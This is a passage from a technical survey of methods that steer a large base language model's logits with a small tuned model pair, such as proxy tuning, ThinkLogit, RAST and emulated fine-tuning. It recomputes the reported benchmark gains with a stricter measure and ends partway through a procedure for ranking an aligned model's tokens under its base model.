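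| Test | Large base | Small tuned (7B) | Steered | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

At 70B, the gap closed is 97% on AlpacaFarm, 53% on GSM8K, 100% on ToxiGen, 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 121% on the open version. These average 87.3%, compared with the published 88.1%. The same calculation at 13B gives 91.8%, compared with the published 91.1%. Rounding in the scores is too small to explain the 70B difference, but neither difference affects the conclusion.

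The results behind the average vary widely. On arithmetic, steering achieved about half of what direct fine-tuning did, and the 121% on open TruthfulQA offsets much of that shortfall in the average. If the 121% were counted as 100%, the average would fall to 83%.

### A stricter measure

The 7B chat model scores far above the 70B base model on every test, so a user could get most of the improvement by dropping the large model altogether. A stricter measure starts from the small tuned model and asks how much of a large tuned model's advantage over it steering delivers:

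$$\text{stricter measure} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{small tuned}}{\text{directly tuned} - \text{small tuned}}$$

The table compares the two measures at 70B. The middle column shows how much of the gap the 7B chat model closes by itself, calculated as if it were the steered model.

| Test | Gap closed by steering | Gap closed by the 7B chat model alone | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 97% | 91% | 70% |
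| GSM8K | 53% | 32% | 31% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | 100% | – |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 65% | 52% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 121% | 107% | – |
| Average | 87% | 76% | – |

At 70B, the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap, so adding the 70B model contributes only 11 points of the 87% that steering closes. At 13B, the 7B chat model alone closes 87% and steering closes 92%. The steering figure is higher at 13B because a 7B chat model is closer in quality to a 13B chat model than to a 70B one, not because steering works better there. On AlpacaFarm, steering the 13B model gained 0.9 points over the 7B chat model's score, a gain of 19% on the stricter measure.

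The two measures differ because gap closed includes everything that fine-tuning provides, while the stricter measure includes only what the larger model adds. For example, fine-tuning teaches a model to answer the question at all, which a 7B model can learn as well as a 70B one.

Gap closed also depends on the base model's score, which varies with the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave no worked examples in their prompts, and without them a base model often fails to give a usable answer. If a few examples had raised the 70B base model from 9.6% to 25% on GSM8K, the gap closed would have been 26% instead of 53%, even though the steered model would be no worse. The stricter measure would still be 31%, since it doesn't use the base model's score.

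The ratio is undefined on ToxiGen, where both chat models score 0.0%, and meaningless on open TruthfulQA, where the 70B chat model does worse than the 7B one. It is also unstable whenever the two tuned models score nearly the same. AlpacaFarm comes close to this problem because its opponent, text-davinci-003, is weak. Even the 7B chat model beats it more than four times out of five, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The 70% on AlpacaFarm is calculated from a difference of 7.9 points between the chat models, compared with 28.8 points on GSM8K.

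### Code, trivia and arithmetic

Chat training covers many abilities at once, but Liu and colleagues also tested training for a single purpose. For code, they used CodeLlama-Python 7B as the small tuned model and compared the results with the larger CodeLlama-Python models. They tested on CodexEval, which has 164 short Python functions to complete, and on 200 Python problems from DS-1000, a collection taken from the programming site Stack Overflow. The score estimates how often at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. For trivia and arithmetic, they fine-tuned Llama-2 at all three sizes on the training questions of TriviaQA and GSM8K.

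| Test and target size | Large base | Small tuned (7B) | Steered | Directly tuned | Gap closed | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval, 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | −33% |
| CodexEval, 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| DS-1000, 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% | below −100% |
| DS-1000, 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −21% |
| TriviaQA, 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% | 3% |
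| TriviaQA, 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 84% | 32% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |

In the paper's summary of the code results, the steered 13B model improves on the base model by 32 points on CodexEval. It also scored 3.2 points below the 7B code model used to steer it. That difference is only about five of the 164 problems, but on DS-1000 the steered model scored almost 11 points below the 7B code model, or about 22 of the 200 problems.

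The other rows of the table are evidence against the researchers' general explanation that a larger base model can't help a small model that is already specialised. The 7B arithmetic model was also specialised, yet adding the difference between the 70B and 7B base models raised its score from 40.6% to 53.9%. The 70B CodeLlama model scored 20 points higher than the 7B one, so size also helps code models when the larger model is itself trained on code.

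A narrower explanation based on the small models' training fits better. The model tuned for arithmetic made two passes over about 7,500 worked solutions, while CodeLlama was trained at length on general code and then on Python, which moved the 7B model far from its base. The difference between the two base models shows where the large one would correct the original 7B model, and many of those corrections may no longer suit the 7B CodeLlama. A 7B pair also cannot pass on what only a 70B model would learn from code.

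Later work suggests that code itself isn't the obstacle. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) steered a 14B Qwen2.5 model with a 7B pair that differed only by reinforcement learning on code. This raised average accuracy on three coding benchmarks from 62.1% to 66.5%. The results table omits the 7B model's own scores and those of a directly trained 14B model, so we can't tell from it how much of the possible gain steering achieved.

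The proxy tuning paper's best result is on trivia questions at 70B. Answers must be short and match the reference exactly. The small model supplies that format, and the large model supplies the fact. At 13B, proxy tuning scored only 0.1 points above the small tuned model, while direct fine-tuning scored 3.7 points above it. Combining the models evidently helps only when the large base model contains a good deal more factual knowledge than the small one.

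### ThinkLogit and the 1.5B guide

Long reasoning is a harder test because one bad step can ruin an answer of several thousand tokens. ThinkLogit (Zhang et al., Findings of ACL 2026) uses R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the small tuned model, or guide, to steer Qwen2.5-32B. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a suitable directly tuned model for comparison because it was trained on the same kind of data as the guide. A second directly tuned model, s1.1-32B, was trained on only 1,000 examples.

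The benchmarks are two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the easier AMC competition, the hardest problems in MATH-500, doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The table also includes ThinkLogit-DPO, a variant with a retrained guide. Each score is the average accuracy over eight attempts, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Unsteered 32B | 1.5B guide | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
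|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

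The reported gain of 21.5% is relative to the unsteered model's score. In absolute terms, the average rose by 7.5 points. This closes 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The "stricter" measure is more lenient here because the guide's average is lower than the target's. A demanding test has to start from whichever existing model is better on each benchmark. By that standard, the average starting score is 37.5%, and ThinkLogit closes 22% of the remaining gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The choice of starting point matters a lot on AIME 2025. ThinkLogit closes 41% of the gap there, but nearly all of that gain comes from the guide, which already scored 18.8%. ThinkLogit's 19.2% is one more correct answer out of 240, from eight attempts at each of 30 problems.

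On the other five benchmarks, the steered model scores about 5 to 8 points higher than the better of the two models, which shows that it combines their abilities. Longer answers alone don't explain these gains. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues made the unsteered model keep writing by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its answers grew to about 8,000 tokens, but its accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 57.2% to 49.1%.

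The experiments capped every answer at 8,192 tokens. The cap hardly affects the unsteered model, which averaged about 1,100 tokens on AIME 2025. The steered model averaged almost 6,000, so many of its answers must have reached the limit, as probably did many from the directly tuned models. A higher cap would probably raise the scores of both kinds of model, but it's impossible to predict whether the percentage of the gap closed would rise or fall. The reported percentages therefore apply only to answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

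More tokens would not have improved some of the long answers. On a geometry problem from the failure analysis in the later version of the paper, the steered model set up the equations correctly but missed the one idea needed to solve them, that a family of line segments touches a common curve. It rederived the same condition in different words for over 1,000 tokens, then guessed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the guide's influence, which they say kept the target from stopping when it lacked that idea.

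How close the result comes also depends on the number of attempts allowed. The first version of the paper also counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. On the two AIME sets and AMC 2023 together, ThinkLogit-DPO closed 57% of the gap to s1.1-32B in average accuracy, but 87% when one success in eight was enough. The steered model can often reach the right answer, but less reliably than a directly tuned one. This lower reliability matters less where a program can check the answers, as it can with code.

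### Training the guide on the target's errors

A guide trained to reason without the target may cause errors on problems that the target would have solved. ThinkLogit-DPO retrains the guide to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues had both models attempt problems from the MATH training set and paired a correct solution from one with an incorrect solution from the other. Some pairs prefer the target's short correct solution to the guide's long wrong one, which trains the guide not to disrupt correct solutions. The rest prefer the guide's long correct solution to the target's short wrong one, which makes the guide favor correct solutions more strongly where the target fails. DPO on 10,000 such pairs adjusted 78 million parameters of the small guide and none of the large target.

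The average rose by one point over plain ThinkLogit. The four mathematics benchmarks gained 1.7 points on average, while programming lost 1.7, probably because the pairs contained only mathematics.

Most other ways of retraining the guide made it worse at steering. On AMC 2023, the original guide brought the target to 62.2%, and the mixed pairs raised this to 63.7%. Using only one type of pair, or pairs made entirely from the guide's own solutions, gave between 51.9% and 58.8%. Supervised fine-tuning of the guide on correct solutions gave between 44.7% and 60.9%, depending on which model had written them. Zhang and colleagues report that training on correct solutions from the target or the guide did improve the guide's own reasoning. A small model's own score therefore does not reliably predict how well it will steer.

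In the first version, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 32B model on 10,000 correct solutions from the 1.5B guide. Accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 8.3%, and on AMC 2023 it rose from 57.2% to 61.6%, just below ThinkLogit's 62.2%. They conclude that copying reasoning into the large model doesn't improve its problem solving. But the fine-tuned model's answers on AIME 2025 averaged only about 1,500 tokens, so it evidently hadn't learned to write long solutions. Since s1.1-32B reached 25.4% on the same test after training on 1,000 examples from a much better teacher, the data or the training set-up probably caused the failure.

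The results also depended on the settings. In the first version, steering began only after 100 tokens. Without that delay, accuracy on AMC 2023 was 50.9%, lower than with no steering. It was 36.6% at a steering strength of 0.5 and 41.9% at 1.5. These comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main results, so a new user should choose the settings on separate problems and may see smaller gains.

### Emulating reinforcement learning

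Zhang and colleagues also used two guides trained by reinforcement learning. The first, trained on only one or two problems, steered the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and raised its accuracy from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. The second, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after further reinforcement learning. It steered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025.

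All four results improve on both the guide and the target, but the gains are small. A gain of 2.9 points is seven more correct answers out of 240, and those 240 answers cover only 30 different problems. The first version of the paper also tested the first guide on AMC 2023, where accuracy stayed at 57.2%, and on a set of hard MATH problems, where it rose from 50.8% to 61.1%. None of these comparisons included a directly trained 32B model, so the experiments show that a shift from reinforcement learning can help a large model, including one with extensive reasoning training, but not how much of the effect of direct reinforcement learning it reproduces.

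*RAST* supplies the missing comparison. Ouyang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models and public versions trained by the same reinforcement learning recipe at each size. These are the averages over their six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Target and small pair | Large base | Small tuned | Steered | Directly tuned | Gap closed | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, 14B pair | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 81% | 51% |
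| 32B, 7B pair | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 62% | 35% |
| 14B, 7B pair | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 85% | 42% |

These results are better than most of those for chat training, and the steered 32B model even beat the directly trained model on one benchmark. This is probably because this kind of training changes little. When Ouyang and colleagues fed the tuned 32B model's solutions to its base model, the base model's top choice matched the next token over 95% of the time. The small pair therefore only has to reproduce a small change, confined to a few tokens, which leaves less room for error.

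However, steering the 32B model with the 7B pair means running 46 billion parameters, and the table shows that the result is no better than the tuned 14B model's 53.5%. Wherever a tuned model of intermediate size exists, it may match the steered model while using much less compute.

Recovery was weakest on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the 14B pair closed 62% of the gap and scored 29% to 30% on the stricter measure. With a 1.5B pair, the steered 32B model averaged only 49.3%, below the tuned 7B model alone. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch between the prompt used for steering and the one used to train the small model. They report that this pair recovered 84.1% of the gap on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, but the scores they list (21.0%, 25.1% and 33.6%) give only 33%. The 8B Llama-3.1 pair raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on GSM8K from 56.1%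 to 82.2%, but added 7 points or less on each of the five harder benchmarks.

### Tests with images, and some negative results

In models that also take images as input, the advantage of steering varies more. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) steered the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL with several 7B models trained by reinforcement learning, using a strength of 0.5. One of the 7B models, VL-Rethinker, has 32B and 72B counterparts, so steering can be compared fairly with direct fine-tuning at those sizes.

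Across five benchmarks, this pair raised the 32B model's average from 56.8% to 58.4%, compared with 58.5% for the directly trained model. This closed 93% of the gap, but direct training gained less than two points, so small changes in any score would alter that percentage considerably. At 72B, where direct training gained almost five points, steering closed 45% of the gap. Because the untuned large models outperform the 7B guide here, the share of the gap closed is the more demanding measure.

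Some combinations lowered accuracy. One guide lowered the 72B model's accuracy on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, by 1.9 points, and two of the three lowered it by 1.6 to 1.8 points on another reasoning benchmark. On MMMU, which requires knowledge from many subjects, every guide lowered the 32B model's accuracy by 0.4 points, and the gains at 72B weren't statistically significant. Xiao and colleagues point out that the guides themselves had gained little on MMMU, so they had little improvement to pass on.

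In a smaller experiment on counting, depth and distance in pictures, Xiao and colleagues trained one 2B guide by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning on the same material. The supervised guide scored higher on its own, at 61.0% against 58.4%, but steering with it left the 7B target at 62.5%, compared with 62.7% unsteered. The reinforcement learning guide raised the target to 66.3%. This exceeds the 63.4% of a 7B model after direct supervised fine-tuning, but the fair comparison would be with a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning, which the experiment didn't include. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always produce a poor guide, since ThinkLogit's main guide was trained that way. The result is further evidence that a guide has to be tested together with its target.

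ThinkLogit, RAST and ProxyThinker use target models from 2024 and early 2025. It is an open question whether a small pair can close as much of the gap to direct fine-tuning for the large models of 2026.

### Does steering preserve knowledge better?

Direct fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining, a loss that researchers sometimes call the alignment tax. Steering leaves the large model's weights alone, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it may therefore preserve more knowledge. Their evidence comes from the open version of TruthfulQA:

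| Model | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, steered | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| 13B, directly tuned | 87.3% | 93.0% |
| 70B base | 60.0% | 93.6% |
| 70B, steered | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| 70B, directly tuned | 85.8% | 93.8% |

At 70B, the difference in truthfulness is 6.5 points, or about 53 of the 817 questions, which is too large to be chance. But it isn't clear that pretraining knowledge explains the difference. The untuned 70B base model has all of that knowledge and gives true answers only 60% of the time, so most of the improvement must come from the shift. Part of the shift's effect may be caution, which makes answers more truthful but less informative, and the steered models are slightly less informative than the directly tuned ones.

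Some of that caution may come from the small model, since the steered 70B model's change in behaviour comes from the 7B chat model. The smaller chat models score slightly higher on answers that are both true and informative, with 81.3% for the 7B model, 80.4% for the 13B and 79.6% for the 70B.

Direct fine-tuning does better on tests that require a definite answer. When the same TruthfulQA questions are multiple-choice, the directly tuned 70B model picks the true answer 68.3% of the time and the steered one 59.2%. This gap would be hard to explain if direct fine-tuning had erased the relevant facts. Direct fine-tuning also leads on TriviaQA, a more straightforward test of factual knowledge, by 0.4 points at 70B and 3.6 points at 13B.

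*ProxyThinker* reports limited evidence to the contrary. On MMMU, direct training lowered the 32B model's score from 67.5% to 65.6%, while the steered versions scored 67.1%. The benchmark has 900 questions, so steering and direct training differ by about 14 answers. At 72B, direct training raised the score.

*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) makes a related claim for medicine. It applies an older clinical model's shift to a newer general model, even if their vocabularies differ, and reports that the newer model keeps its general performance. A user can also get the original model back by switching the shift off, which needs no experiment to confirm. A different test would be needed to tell whether the steered model, with the shift on, knows more than a directly tuned one. It would establish which facts the base model can produce with a suitable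 prompt, then count how many of them the steered and directly tuned models each get wrong.

### When steering is enough

Steering comes closest to direct fine-tuning when the large base model already has the necessary knowledge or ability and the small pair only has to change how it responds, as in trivia with the 70B model. Steering falls well short when fine-tuning has to teach the ability itself and a large model would learn more from the training than a small one, as with CodeLlama. Arithmetic and long reasoning fall in between, because a better method helps only as far as the large model can carry out each step.

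Before committing to steering or direct fine-tuning, a practitioner can compare the steered model with the small tuned model and the large base model, each run alone. Giving the base model a few worked examples helps its score reflect ability as well as format. If steering doesn't clearly beat the better of the two, it isn't worth the extra compute.

If it does, one still needs to estimate how much direct fine-tuning would add. Many model families have public tuned versions at several sizes, so one can steer a medium-sized base model with the small pair and compare it with the tuned version of the same size. For a 1.5B pair and a 32B target, the trial could use a 7B or 14B model. It will probably overestimate how close the steered 32B model would come to direct fine-tuning, because in *RAST* the same 7B pair closed 85% of the gap for the 14B model but only 62% for the 32B one. A poor trial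 result is therefore a good reason to train the large model directly.

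## Separating the effects of pretraining size and fine-tuning size

When a developer releases a chat model in two sizes, each has normally been both pretrained and fine-tuned at its own size. If the larger model makes fewer factual errors, comparing the two can't show which stage accounts for the difference. Mitchell and colleagues first developed EFT to separate these effects and test the common belief that a model's knowledge and skills come from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly filters them.

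### The two missing combinations

With Llama-2 at 7B and 70B, there are four possible combinations of sizes:

| | Fine-tuning at 7B | Fine-tuning at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 7B | Llama-2-chat 7B | Down-scaled model |
| Pretraining at 70B | Up-scaled model | Llama-2-chat 70B |

Meta trained the two chat models, and the arithmetic supplies the other two:

$$s_{\text{up}} = s_{\text{70B base}} + (s_{\text{7B chat}} - s_{\text{7B base}})$$

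$$s_{\text{down}} = s_{\text{7B base}} + (s_{\text{70B chat}} - s_{\text{70B base}})$$

Up-scaling computes the same sum of logits as proxy tuning. Comparing the 7B chat model with the up-scaled model shows the effect of increasing the pretraining size, and comparing it with the down-scaled model shows the effect of increasing the fine-tuning size.

Mitchell and colleagues ran this experiment on three model families: Llama-1 with the Vicuna chat models, Llama-2 with its own chat models, and Falcon at 7B and 180B with its instruct and chat models. The prompts were 256 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues (HH) and 256 short questions from ELI5, which are harder and more factual. They used GPT-4 to count the factual errors in each answer and to estimate the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied, which was their measure of helpfulness.

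They then rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1, the same calculation as the stricter measure in the previous section. A higher factuality score means fewer errors.

| Family and prompts | Helpfulness, up-scaled | Helpfulness, down-scaled | Factuality, up-scaled | Factuality, down-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, HH | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
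| Llama-2, HH | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Falcon, HH | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.58 | −2.39 |
| Llama-1, ELI5 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2, ELI5 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −1.53 |
| Published average | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

On average, a larger base model delivered 67% of the improvement in factuality but only 30% of the improvement in helpfulness. Larger-scale fine-tuning contributed more to helpfulness than to factuality. It improved helpfulness more than a larger base model did in all six comparisons. The larger base model improved factuality more in five of the six. The exception was Llama-1 on ELI5, where larger-scale fine-tuning removed more errors.

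The published average of 0.31 for down-scaled factuality is misleading. The six scores average −0.35, and they give 0.31 only if the two negative Falcon scores count as zero. Those two scores are very poor; on HH, the down-scaled Falcon model made more errors than the 7B model, and the difference was more than twice the gap between the 7B and 180B models.

The models were also less well matched than they appear in the two-by-two table. The largest Vicuna model had 33B parameters, while the large Llama-1 base model had 65B. Mitchell and colleagues list no 33B base model, so they may have subtracted the 65B model from the 33B Vicuna. Both mismatches should have favoured up-scaling on factuality, so they don't explain the Llama-1 exception. For Falcon, the two 180B models didn't fit in memory together at full precision, so down-scaling used 8-bit versions, while up-scaling used 16-bit ones.

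A further test in the conference version of the paper varied the benefit from pretraining by multiplying the difference between the large and small base models' logits by 1, 1.2 or 1.5 before adding it to the small chat model's logits. With Llama-2 on ELI5, larger multipliers reduced factual errors further but made responses somewhat less helpful, which fits the main result. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the combined model solved 22.0% with a multiplier of 1, 24.4% with 1.2 and 25.6% with 1.5, compared with 12.8% for the 7B chat model and 28.0% for the 70B one. The 70B base model alone solved 20.7%, so most of the gain on code was available without any chat training. The specialised CodeLlama pair mostly lost accuracy when combined with a larger base model.

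### Fine-tuning size or approximation error

The up-scaled model has two roles that are hard to reconcile. As a substitute for direct fine-tuning, it should score 1 on everything, and any shortfall is an error of the method. In the two-by-two experiment, the same shortfall measures the benefit of fine-tuning a larger model. When up-scaling scores 0.30 on helpfulness, the missing 0.70 could be either the method's error or the benefit of larger fine-tuning.

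Down-scaling scored 0.73 on helpfulness, so an error that affects both combinations equally can't explain the pattern. If the arithmetic simply degraded every answer, down-scaling should also have done badly.

Part of this result could come from uneven error in the method. The down-scaled sum equals the large chat model's logits plus the small base model's logits minus the large base model's logits. The difference between the two base models is contrastive decoding with its sign reversed, so it favours the kind of token that contrastive decoding is meant to avoid. The sum can also give a high score to a token to which the large base model assigns almost no probability. Down-scaled models may therefore make extra factual errors unrelated to the size of their pretraining, which would exaggerate the importance of a large base model.

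Falcon's negative scores suggest a problem of this kind. The down-scaled model has the same 7B base as the small instruct model, so a lack of pretrained knowledge can't explain why it made more errors than that model. The reversed difference or the 8-bit rounding might be responsible. Or the larger model's fine-tuning might encourage detailed answers, which a 7B base model fills with invented facts.

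Knowledge can also leak in the other direction, because the large pair's shift can carry some of the large models' extra knowledge into the down-scaled model. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the small base model gives "1955" a probability of 0.60 and Paris and Beijing 0.20 each. The large base model gives them 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. If fine-tuning at the large size only taught the model to avoid the year, it would raise the probabilities of both cities by the same factor, and the down-scaled model would still give them equal probability. But fine-tuning may also strengthen the large model's existing preference for Paris. Suppose the large tuned model gives the three tokens 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The down-scaled model then answers "Paris" 74% of the time, although the small base model gives both cities the same probability. This improvement would count as an effect of larger fine-tuning, even though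 the knowledge came from larger pretraining.

There is a more basic limit to the design. Experimenters often use a two-by-two table to find out whether one factor changes the effect of the other. Adding the two formulas above gives

$$s_{\text{up}} + s_{\text{down}} = s_{\text{7B chat}} + s_{\text{70B chat}}$$

For any given text, a larger base model changes the logits by exactly the same amount whatever size of fine-tuning it is combined with. The method assumes that pretraining and fine-tuning work independently, so the published averages are not evidence that they do, even though they add up to about 1 for each quality (0.30 + 0.73 and 0.67 + 0.31). The second sum also depends on counting Falcon's negative scores as zero.

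### How far to trust the judge

Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4's fact-checking with that of paid human annotators. They used 100 ELI5 answers from Falcon-40B-instruct and compared only whether each answer was judged to contain any error. GPT-4's judgements matched the annotators' on 61% of the answers. GPT-4 marked about half of the answers as containing an error, so annotators guessing at random would have matched it about 50% of the time.

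The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. If GPT-4 and the annotators made mistakes independently, these figures would imply that GPT-4 was about 86% accurate and the annotators about 65%. GPT-4 could be less accurate if both tended to miss the same errors. The check gives some confidence in large measured differences in factuality, but it covered one model's answers and relied on the researchers' own judgments.

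They report no similar check for helpfulness, where a judge is more likely to reward style. They warned GPT-4 in the prompt that longer answers aren't necessarily better, but didn't mention tone, confidence or layout. The down-scaled model uses the large chat model's logits and may keep much of its phrasing. Vicuna was also trained on ChatGPT conversations, and GPT-4 might prefer their style because it comes from the same company. Some of the 0.73 could therefore come from answers that sound like the large chat model's but aren't more useful.

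### Reasoning models

Reasoning benchmarks have answers that a program can check, which removes the judge. Ouyang and colleagues didn't run down-scaling, but their RAST experiments combined several sizes of Qwen2.5 base model with shifts from reinforcement learning at several sizes. These are averages over their six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Base model | 1.5B shift | 7B shift | 14B shift | 32B shift |
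|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.5 | 50.9 | – | – |
| 14B | 47.1 | 52.0 | 53.5 | – |
| 32B | 49.3 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

When the base model and the shift are the same size, the score is that of the directly trained model. The tuned 7B model scores 50.9% in mathematics. Applying the 7B shift to a 32B base model adds 2.8 points, and replacing that shift with the 32B one adds another 5.1. By this count, the increase in fine-tuning size accounts for almost two-thirds of the gain. The 1.5B column is less reliable because of the prompt mismatch mentioned earlier.

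The split varies by benchmark. On EFT's scale from 0 to 1, the 32B base model combined with the 7B shift scores 0.79 on Minerva's science and mathematics questions, but 0.18 on AMC and 0.07 on AIME 2024. A larger base model helps least on the hardest competition problems. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their 1.5B guide and 32B target. Measured against R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the combination scores 0.48 on doctoral-level science questions and 0.02 on AIME 2025. But their guide came from a base model specialised in mathematics, so the science result may reflect the content of the target's pretraining as well as its size.

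These results broadly support EFT's conclusion about knowledge, but they don't establish that models learn more from large-scale reinforcement learning than from small-scale training. The 32B shift may work better because it was learned on the 32B base model, as in the Yo-Yo Ma example. Ouyang and colleagues also used the 32B model's solutions to 50 problems to measure how similar in direction the shifts from different model sizes were. Steering recovered more of the benefit of direct training when the shifts were more similar, so some of the shortfall in up-scaling probably comes from differences in what training does at each size.

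The combined model can also behave differently from the model it is meant to emulate. With the 14B shift and several attempts per problem, the steered 32B model solved at least as many problems as the directly trained one on all six benchmarks, although its average accuracy per attempt was lower. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that combining models makes the solutions more varied. An up-scaled model's score thus includes some benefit from combining models that changing the pretraining or fine-tuning size would not produce.

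### Other ways to separate the stages

Combining the same models by a different rule can change the result. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let the large base model write until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, then insert one word from a small tuned model. On EFT's scale, this method's average scores across 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are 1.08 for Llama-2, 0.78 for Gemma-2 and 1.20 for OLMo. Proxy tuning, which they ran on samples of 200 questions per benchmark, would score roughly 0.75, 0.29 and 0.63.

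For Gemma-2, the apparent benefit of a larger base model depends heavily on the method. When Fei and colleagues varied its base and tuned model sizes separately, a larger base model helped, but a larger tuned model made little difference. This conflicts with the RAST results, although Fei and colleagues used general chat models and mostly easier problems.

The kind of fine-tuning also matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) kept the model size fixed and tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They identified 5 to 15 types of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and found a direction in the base model's internal activations that induces each type. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, a classifier built from the reasoning model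 picked a type of step, and the program pushed the base model's activations in the direction for that type.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, this recovered about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four that learned from a stronger model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while learning from another model's solutions teaches it new ones. The 11% figure could also mean that a few directions are too crude to reproduce what learning from solutions changed. Either way, a result from one kind of fine-tuning may not hold for another. Recovery for the second group rose with model size, from almost nothing for the two smallest models to 15–20% at 14B and 32B.

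Comparisons of finished models of different sizes agree with EFT's finding on factuality. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that knowledge recall keeps improving with model size, while the benefit from reasoning grows little beyond about 8B parameters. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also finds that knowledge rises more reliably with size than reasoning does. It cautions that larger models may also differ in architecture, training data and instruction tuning, so these comparisons can't show that the improvement comes from one training stage.

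A newer approach transfers the change in weights instead of the change in logits. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) presents THESEUS, which adapts a fine-tuning update from one model to another of a different width by matching the update's effect rather than its individual values. An up-scaled or down-scaled model built this way would be a single network and would avoid EFT's token-by-token errors, but the transfer could introduce other errors.

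The most direct approach is to train the models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments with ten model sizes and eleven pretraining budgets, the largest a thousand times the smallest, followed by the same fine-tuning on puzzles. The experiments varied model size and amount of pretraining separately, so they could distinguish two effects that EFT does not separate. At each size, models with stronger pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning.

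These experiments also showed the kind of interaction that EFT rules out by construction. Fine-tuning on answers alone improved accuracy on the first attempt at every scale. With 16 attempts, however, the gain shrank as scale increased, and larger models did better if the training examples included written reasoning. The models were small and the task was narrow, but the result is direct evidence that the value of a fine-tuning method can depend on the model's scale.

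## Finding where base and aligned models differ

To find which words of an answer depend on fine-tuning, researchers compare an aligned model (one tuned to follow instructions and avoid harm) with its base model at every token. Benchmark scores can't show this because they measure whole answers.

### Ranking the aligned model's tokens

Most of these comparisons build on a procedure that Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced. They are a different group from the one that tested implicit rewards. The procedure has four steps:

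1. Give the aligned model a question and let it answer with greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the answer, give the base model the question and the answer up to that point.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and record the rank of the token that the aligned model chose.
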